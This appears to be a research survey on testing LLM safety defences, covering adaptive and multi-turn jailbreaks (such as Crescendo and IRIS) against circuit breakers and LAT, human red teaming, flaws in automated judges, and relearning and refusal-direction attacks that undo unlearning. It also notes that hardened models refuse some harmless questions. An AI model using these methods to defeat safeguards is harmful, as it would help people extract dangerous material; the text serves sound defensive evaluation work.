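A low attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence that a defence works. A prompt optimised against one model exploits that model's particular weaknesses, so it may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the defence. The developer may also have trained on similar prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported ASRs near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One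 model trained to resist prompt injection had an ASR of 2% on a standard static benchmark and 96% under adaptive attack.

Running a standard optimiser such as GCG on the defended model is a stronger test than a fixed list of prompts, but it is still weak if the tester leaves the settings unchanged and stops early. Knowing how the defence works can help the attacker further. MELON looks for injected instructions by running the model twice, and attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this design and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Nasr and colleagues stress that no such test can prove a defence robust. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when more effort went into it.

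### Circuit breakers under successive attacks

Few defences have faced as many later attacks as circuit breakers. In the original tests by Zou and colleagues, embedding-space attacks succeeded on 9.6% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 15.7% to Mistral 7B. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) considered these rates suspiciously low, because the attacker can set the embeddings to any values, and in other fields such unrestricted attacks should always succeed. The low rates could therefore mean that the attack's optimisation had failed.

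With a better-configured attack, they reached success rates of 51.7% and 57.2% on the two defended models, which Zou and colleagues had also tested. When they judged several outputs per request instead of one, the rate was 100%.

The attack's goal mattered as well as its settings. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that all the original attacks tried to force the model to begin with a particular compliant phrase. The defended model was moderately vulnerable to attacks that aimed for a different opening and highly vulnerable to an attack guided by its internal activations, even when the attack text had to read fluently.

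*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* changed the attack's goal in another way, by adding an objective to suppress the model's internal refusal signal. The resulting attack, IRIS, succeeded 25% of the time against circuit breakers, compared with 2.5% for GCG with full access to the weights. Prompts found this way also work on other requests and other models, so the attacker doesn't need many queries to the target or access to its token probabilities.

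### People with a chat window

Human attackers did much better than the automated attacks of the time, even though the humans had less access to the model. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red teamers, people who test models by attacking them. The red teamers used an ordinary chat interface and couldn't see the model's internals or prefill its answers. Up to three of them worked separately on each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request.

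The table gives success rates in per cent. DeRTa is a form of refusal training that also teaches the model to refuse partway through an answer. The automated figures for Cygnet, the hardened model from Gray Swan AI, come from Zou's own tests.

| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Best single automated attack | Any automated attack | Human red teamers | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
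| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 16.5 |

Automated attacks gave the wrong ranking of the defences. Circuit breakers and LAT looked almost equally robust, yet people broke LAT far more often, and Cygnet did worse than plain circuit breakers against people despite its perfect automated score. The human success rates are probably too low, because Li and colleagues discarded any success that GPT-4o did not also judge harmful. For circuit breakers, GPT-4o accepted 88.4% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved. Without that filter, the human success rate against circuit breakers would have been about 58%.

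The human and automated attacks in the table are less comparable than they appear. The human red teamers could use several turns of conversation, while every automated attack had a single turn, and the comparison didn't control for cost. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. But no group of red teamers was limited to a single turn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conversation from that of human ingenuity.

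Red teamers also complained that the circuit breaker, LAT and Cygnet models all gave poor responses to some harmless questions. This made the models inconvenient for ordinary users, and a patient attacker could still jailbreak them.

The same team tested unlearning by applying RMU to Llama 3 8B and rewriting 43 WMDP biology questions as open-ended questions. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity, so they had 240 hours in total instead of 30 minutes per question. They recovered answers to 11 more questions than six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average.

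These attackers used only prompts, so at least some of the knowledge must still have been in the model's weights. In the original RMU tests, linear probes had found little trace of such knowledge, but a probe reads only the states that one plain question produces, and a long conversation can produce different states.

### What a conversation does to the representations

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined why jailbreaks spread over several turns work so well. They used Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates by building on the model's answers. In its automated form, one language model writes the prompts and another judges the replies. Across ten harmful goals, with 20 runs planned for each, the attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against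 the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker version.

The effect varied widely around the average from goal to goal. Circuit breakers cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal, but the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. With 20 runs per goal, these percentages should be multiples of 5, so some runs evidently weren't counted. With so few runs, differences on a single goal could easily be due to chance.

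To examine the model's internal representations, the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand and kept the final harmful answers. They then trained small classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless single-turn answers using each token's representation. On new single-turn examples from the circuit-breaker model, the classifier was 99.9% accurate.

The researchers next fed the model the same final answer repeatedly, each time with more of the preceding conversation. As the conversation grew, the classifier usually labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. Most of the drop generally came when they added just one earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same material, the share labelled harmful rose again.

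This plausibly explains how the attack gets past circuit breakers. The defence learned to disrupt representations like those of harmful single-turn text. A gradual conversation keeps the representation in the region of harmless text, so the defence has little to disrupt, even while the model writes the harmful answer.

How the conversation is divided into turns seems to matter less than its content. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into one user prompt, the representations were almost identical and the attack generally still worked. When the model's earlier answers were hidden, the classifier scored the final answer as more harmful in some of the five cases, but its score changed little in others.

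The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have responded to some other difference between conversations and single requests. Even then, the defence would have the same problem, because it also learned from single-turn text. Training on long conversations is the obvious remedy, but the experiment did not test it.

### An attacker trained on the defended model

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts. The model received a score for the result of each prompt and updated its weights to write better ones. Against circuit breakers, it succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so a faulty automatic judge doesn't explain the result.

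They group circuit breakers with defences trained on known attacks, and blame the failure on that training being too narrow. That description fits poorly, because circuit breakers are trained on harmful answers precisely to avoid the need for a list of attacks. Bullwinkel's explanation, that the harmful answer no longer looks harmful inside the model, fits better.

Nasr and colleagues also argue that adversarial training gives robustness only if it searches for new attacks during training, and then only against the kind of attack it searches for. LAT runs such a search, but for small changes to hidden states. Li's red teamers instead wrote ordinary conversations, and they broke the LAT model more often than the circuit-breaker model.

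Newer tests seem to contradict the 100% figure. Gong and colleagues (2026) found that five multi-turn attacks succeeded against circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B 17.0% of the time on average. The average was 45.6% without a defence and 3.0% when they added D-Judge.

Most of the difference probably comes from the strength of the attacks. The five multi-turn attacks are general methods that revise prompts during a conversation, and they were not designed to beat circuit breakers. Nasr's attacker had a large computing budget and learned from the defended model. The lower figure indicates what to expect from someone running a known attack, and the higher one from someone trying to break this particular model. Circuit breakers can therefore reduce casual misuse while offering little protection against a determined attacker.

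Attack strength doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results. Crescendo succeeded at similar rates against the undefended model, 61.0% in Gong's study and 64.2% in Bullwinkel's, but against circuit breakers it succeeded 18.9% of the time in Gong's and 54.2% in Bullwinkel's. The choice of harmful goals may account for part of that gap. The scoring may also contribute, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automatic judge didn't always apply their definition of success.

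The newer defences have been tested less thoroughly. Shah and colleagues tested ACT against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but LIRA has been tested only against the optimised attacks that its own designers ran.

Testing still needs human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios in Nasr's study, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. The adaptive attacks also got past every detection filter the researchers tested, although one filter held the success rate down to 71%.

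### How scoring changes the result

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and report very different success rates. One reason is best-of-$k$ counting, which records a success for a request if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) scored attacks with and without this method. With one input filter in place, the ReNeLLM attack succeeded 23.0% of the time when scored once and 62.0% at the maximum number of queries. The DSN attack's rate rose only from 14.7% to 18.0% against the same filter, so no fixed factor converts one kind of score into the other.

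Which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares random changes to a prompt's letters with suffixes written by a trained model. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the suffixes worked better on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken them by the fifteenth.

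Best-of-k counting also makes an automatic judge's false positives more likely to affect the result. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and an attack produces 100 answers to a request, all harmless. If the errors are independent, there is a $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, chance that the judge will mark at least one answer as harmful and the request will be counted as a success for the attack.

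Such errors are common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had marked as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). In one comparison, an attack that samples up to 10,000 variations of each request appeared strongest, but it became the weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's verdicts of harm that people had confirmed.

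Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers, and combining their verdicts didn't solve the problem. But every answer in the selection had already convinced one judge, so the test left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. It therefore measures accuracy on borderline answers more than judges' overall accuracy.

Judges can also miss real harm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. One common judge had a false-positive rate of 23%, while another missed 74% of the jailbreaks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends strongly on both its instructions and the model behind it.

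The nonsense that circuit breakers produce is especially hard to score, as the gap between the two judges in Simko's embedding tests showed. Scoring errors could also explain part of the rise to 100% that Schwinn and Geisler reported, since judging several outputs gives an automatic judge more chances to accept nonsense. *A Coin Flip for Safety* says judges may do even worse with circuit breakers, but it tested only undefended models.

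Human review catches many of these errors. For the automated attacks, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as a first filter, then had people read all 464 answers it flagged. GPT-4o had often flagged partial answers, harmful text unrelated to the request, and text that merely repeated the prompt. It missed nothing in a sample of 100 answers it had marked as harmless, so it was useful as a filter, but the answers it flagged still needed human review.

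### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know how a defended model would hold up against someone who makes ten attempts at each harmful request. A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Check that the attack works on the undefended model, then adapt it to the defence. Include multi-turn conversations and, if possible, human attackers.
2. Choose 100 harmful requests that played no part in training or tuning the defence. Make ten attempts at each and keep every answer.
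3. Let an automatic judge pick out possible successes. Have people read all of them and a sample of the rest, and count nonsense separately.
4. Report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

If 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate is 5% per try. If every try has the same chance $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

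$$1-(1-p)^k = 1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The developer should then expect an attacker to succeed on about 40 of the 100 requests. With 100 tries per request, the attacker would succeed on about 99. Resisting 95% of attempts is therefore weak protection against anyone who can automate them.

The calculation fails when some requests are easier to break than others. Suppose that 20 of the 100 requests have a 25% chance of success per try and the other 80 have no chance. The average is still 5%, but ten tries would break only about 19 requests, and no number of tries would break more than 20. The protocol therefore counts broken requests directly instead of calculating their number from the average.

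Real requests usually lie between these two cases. Feng and colleagues model the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ tries shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ for large $N$. A small $\alpha$ means many requests are very hard to break. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many tries would leave about 40% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken.

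Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate gave an error of 12.0 points. The formula tends to underestimate the risk because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 tries will never succeed.

Independence can also fail because of how the attempts are made. Repeating an identical prompt doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer, and a hosted service may suspend an account after several suspicious requests. But an attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often on later tries, so the true figure can exceed 40%. The developer can't extrapolate from such an attacker's early tries and has to let the attack run to its full budget.

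## Testing against attackers who can change the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can edit or retrain it and run it without filters or usage limits. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it for what. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute calls the misuse risk from open models' growing hacking ability "persistent and irreversible". Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore try to undo the defence with the means a downloader would have.

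### Removed or merely inexpressible

Whether such an attempt succeeds depends largely on whether training removed the unwanted knowledge or only stopped the model from expressing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would differ if a fact were otherwise. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the original model's weights would be slightly different. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights afterwards contain no trace of which year was right. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning process, the condition is

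$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Easley and Farquhar concede that LIRA may not meet this standard. They do not guarantee that it removes the dangerous knowledge from the model, and they say it may only stop the model from expressing that knowledge. LIRA's design makes this second outcome more likely. On WMDP, LIRA changed how Gemma's middle layers represent a forbidden question but did not change the later layers, so any facts stored there should still be in the model. Easley and Farquhar published no relearning test that would show whether the knowledge remains.

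Shankar and colleagues consider suppression enough to defend against users who try to make a model reproduce copyrighted text, but they require at least true forgetting for hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors.

### Relearning from a few examples

A relearning attack briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model to restore the removed knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on two examples from the forget set up to 20 times and recorded the highest WMDP score reached. On average, the attack closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models' scores for methods without LAT, and 59.9% for the same methods with LAT.

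These percentages overstate how much LAT protected the model. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 35.0% for RMU and from 24.4% to 31.0% for RMU with LAT, a gain of 6.6 points in both cases. The LAT model regained a smaller share of its lost accuracy only because it had lost more to begin with. Final accuracy better measures what an attacker gains, and LAT lowered it by 2 to 8 points across the four comparisons. On biology, RMU ended at 50.3% and RMU with LAT at 43.0%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

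Two documents can't teach a model the answers to a thousand questions, so most of the regained knowledge must still have been in the model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, strengthened this argument with attacks that supply no hazardous knowledge. They tested the published RMU version of Zephyr 7B and two models they had trained themselves. One was trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes forget-set answers less likely, and the other with DPO to refuse questions on the forbidden subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

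| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimised prefix in the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

The last three rows are the most informative because those attacks involve no training. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised accuracy by 24 points, even though deleting weights can't add facts about viruses. Fine-tuning on the ten retain-set examples, which by definition lay outside the forbidden material, lowered the MMLU score by less than two points.

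RMU was the easiest of the three to undo, even though its hidden layers revealed the least about the answers. When Łucki and colleagues tried to decode the answer directly from each layer, they reached at most 31.8% accuracy with the RMU model, compared with 48.2% with the refusal-trained one. Both findings make sense if RMU mainly trains the model to add a disturbance when it detects a forbidden topic. The disturbance would make the layers above it unreadable, but the process that produces the answers would still work once the disturbance was removed. The optimised prefix exploited the same weakness by preventing the model from detecting the topic.

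The 64.7% result for removing directions depends on a comparison with the original model, which an attacker may not have. Łucki and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a substitute by fine-tuning away the protection. Earlier work had reached 54.2% by removing a single direction.

Deeb and Roger gave the attacker far more training data, but none of it revealed the test answers. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and applied unlearning to all of them. The attacker then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the rest (157 questions). Any improvement on the test had to come from knowledge still in the weights. The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

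The measure of success was the recovery rate, which is the retrained model's accuracy divided by that of the original model after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Because the questions have four choices, guessing alone gives a substantial recovery rate. If the original model scores 60%, a model that has lost everything and guesses has a rate of 42%. A rate of 88% still means that most of the knowledge remained, since it corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

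Retraining brought back much of the forgotten material even when RMU unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers kept the recovery rate for these birthdays below 35%, but RMU did not. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, so they are easier to erase. If so, some methods will look more robust on TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about fictitious authors, than they would on real hazardous knowledge.

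A failed attack of this kind doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Retraining works by reversing a general suppression of facts, so it could miss facts that a method had suppressed one by one in different parts of the network. Deeb and Roger tested a partial version of this case by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from one another. A skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces like this, which limits the test's use for hacking ability.

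### Why the knowledge comes back

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why relearning is easy, one by looking at representations and the other by looking at weights. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran principal component analysis on the MLP activations that forget-set text produces in Llama 3.1 8B. This analysis finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along each. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

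Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be a representation in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning. For each component $v_k$, the change ratio is that component's share of the total movement during unlearning, and the recovery ratio is the part of the movement that relearning reverses:

$$\text{Change}_k=\frac{|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_j\rangle|},\qquad \text{Recovery}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}.$$

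If unlearning lowers a representation's value along one component from 10 to 2 and relearning raises it to 9, the recovery ratio is 7/8, or 0.875. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, which often had recovery ratios above 0.9, while the minor components changed little and had lower recovery ratios.

A simplified mathematical model of training shows the same pattern, with a recovery ratio of about $1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T}$ after $T$ relearning steps, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one and is 90% restored after 20 steps. The minor one is then only 2.3% restored, and would need 2,000 steps to reach 90%. By this formula alone, a defence that works on minor components would only delay the attacker. Xiao and colleagues argue that the delay becomes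 permanent because the gradients along minor components differ between examples and average out.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average representation's direction and the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss. Adding MCU to RMU made little difference. On the cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy after Deeb and Roger's retraining attack from 54.6% to 53.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. MCU helped more when combined with collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an existing technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. The best combination also used a loss similar to that of circuit breakers, which pushed the MLPs' outputs to a right angle with the old ones. With that loss alone, accuracy after the attack was 55.8%. Adding CIR lowered it to 37.2%, and adding MCU as well lowered it to 31.6%, with MMLU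 still within half a point of the original.

Most of the gain on that test therefore came from CIR. Xiao and colleagues also report that MCU cut the rise in accuracy during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7, but much of that difference arises because the model without MCU started lower, at 20.2% (below chance) rather than 25.9%. A control experiment does support their explanation. Subtracting the same number of random directions left accuracy at 37.6% after the attack, so the benefit depends on avoiding the dominant directions.

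Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, looked instead at which weights unlearning changes. Earlier work had suggested that an unlearned model resists relearning better the further its weights lie from the original ones. But random noise also moves the weights a long way, and it wrecks the model without targeting any knowledge. Their measure, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), asks whether the changes fall on weights that matter more for forget-set text than for retain-set text. For the weight $W_{ij}$, with input activity $x_j^f$ on forget-set text and $x_j^r$ on retain-set text, they compute

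$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f},\qquad \mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D),$$

where $D$ holds the squared change in every weight. A weight of size 2 whose input has activity 6 on forget-set text and 1.5 on retain-set text has $F=8$ and $R=0.5$. A high FRAG means that unlearning concentrated on weights like this one.

Unlearning should withstand fine-tuning on harmless text because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If the text hardly activates that input, the weight hardly changes, and the effect of unlearning remains. The protection weakens when the attacker also has forget-set text, which activates those inputs again.

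Chen and colleagues tested the measure on TOFU against an attacker with both kinds of text. Over 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between FRAG and the amount of recovered knowledge was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance in weight space. Without the models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG is much less useful for choosing among methods that change nearly every weight. Of four such methods, RMU had the highest average FRAG on both models tested, but it also recovered the most knowledge.

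They turned the principle into a pruning method that deletes the weights most important to the forget set relative to the retain set. They then fine-tuned unlearned versions of Qwen2.5 14B on retain-set text only. The RMU model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 47.9% to 55.2%, nearly the original model's 58.3%, while the pruned model's fell slightly, from 42.9% to 41.7%. The effect of pruning therefore lasted, but it removed only part of the knowledge, since 41.7% is still far above guessing. Pruning also did considerable damage to the rest of the model, lowering MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%.

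### Removing refusal from the weights

An attacker who wants a model to comply may only need to remove its refusal direction, which requires no fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues note that thousands of models altered this way are already online. In a September 2026 comparison, they tested defended versions of Llama 3 8B in three ways. The standard test removes the estimated refusal direction from the activations while the model runs. Circuit breakers, RepBend and triplet training each kept the success rate of this attack below 20%.

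The other two tests were harder. In one, a public tool automatically searched for the weight edit that best removed refusal, and the researchers reported the most successful of 200 attempts. In the other, the attacker re-estimated the direction after each removal, up to eight times, and removed all the directions found. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the last column shows how many harmless but harmful-looking requests each model answered before any attack.

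| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Edit to the weights | Repeated removal, worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 82.3 | – | 20.8 |
| RepBend | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| Triplet | 0.0 (damaged output) | – | 98.0 |
| Triplet with attack module | 30.0 (damaged output) | – | 96.8 |
| Decoy directions | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

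Results on the standard test did not reliably predict results on the others. LAT held the attack success rate to 6.8% on the standard test, but editing the weights removed nearly all of its protection. Triplet training's attack success rate of zero is hard to interpret because the edited model's writing had deteriorated. RepBend has the best record in this comparison, but an attacker who kept re-estimating the direction still succeeded more than half the time.

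The last row is Muhamed's own defence, decoy direction optimisation. It leaves the refusal mechanism alone and tries to distort the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, which comes from comparing average activations. It rewires a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a large shift at right angles to the refusal direction. For example, if the real difference is (3, 0) and the decoy adds (0, 10), the attacker measures (3, 10). This measured direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the real one, so removing it mostly removes the decoy.

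Optimising the decoys takes about two minutes on one GPU and doesn't fine-tune the original weights. The optimised decoys cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85.1% to 1.8% on Llama 3, and to 8% or less on five other model families. Decoys pointing in random directions lowered it only to 72.3%. The 18.0% and 65% in the table come from different versions of the defence. The 18.0% is for a version with one decoy neuron per layer, and the 65% is for a version with more varied decoys, which resists repeated removal better but protects less well against a single removal.

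All these results assume an attacker who doesn't fine-tune and has never had access to the undefended model. The second assumption fails for Llama 3, because anyone can download the original. The defence is only relevant to a developer who hardens a new model and never releases the undefended version.

### Leaving the material out of training

A relearning attack can't recover knowledge that a model never had, so the attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a classifier to recheck some of those documents. Filtering used less than 1%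 as much computation as training, and they saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breakers, with or without LAT. O'Brien reports that filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences applied after training. The difference was clearest when the attacker had no biology texts and fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles instead, which quickly undid the circuit breakers, even with LAT, but did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

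Neither approach was clearly better against attacks that don't change the weights. Circuit breakers gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions and did better against prompts full of worked examples. Filtering gave slightly lower scores when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and it did better against an optimised prompt.

Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models answered well, since they could still read and reason. Filtered models with circuit breakers mostly could not use the passage, so the two defences complement each other. But fine-tuning the models and then giving them the same passages defeated every combination tested. Teaching the models false biology in place of the missing facts didn't help,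 and often raised their scores.

The experiment favoured filtering in one respect, because the list of terms came from the same WMDP texts that the attack used. A developer who had to guess what future attackers would want might leave more gaps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much computation. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, since building WMDP cost over $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

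O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering training data works for every kind of harm. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak. They suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in few documents, and not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. On that view, filtering is an alternative to unlearning but not to jailbreak defences.

Hacking may fall between the two. A developer can leave texts about attacks out of the training data, but breaking into a system also depends on ordinary programming and reasoning, which a model meant to write software has to learn. So filtering would probably reduce hacking ability less than it reduces knowledge of biological threats.
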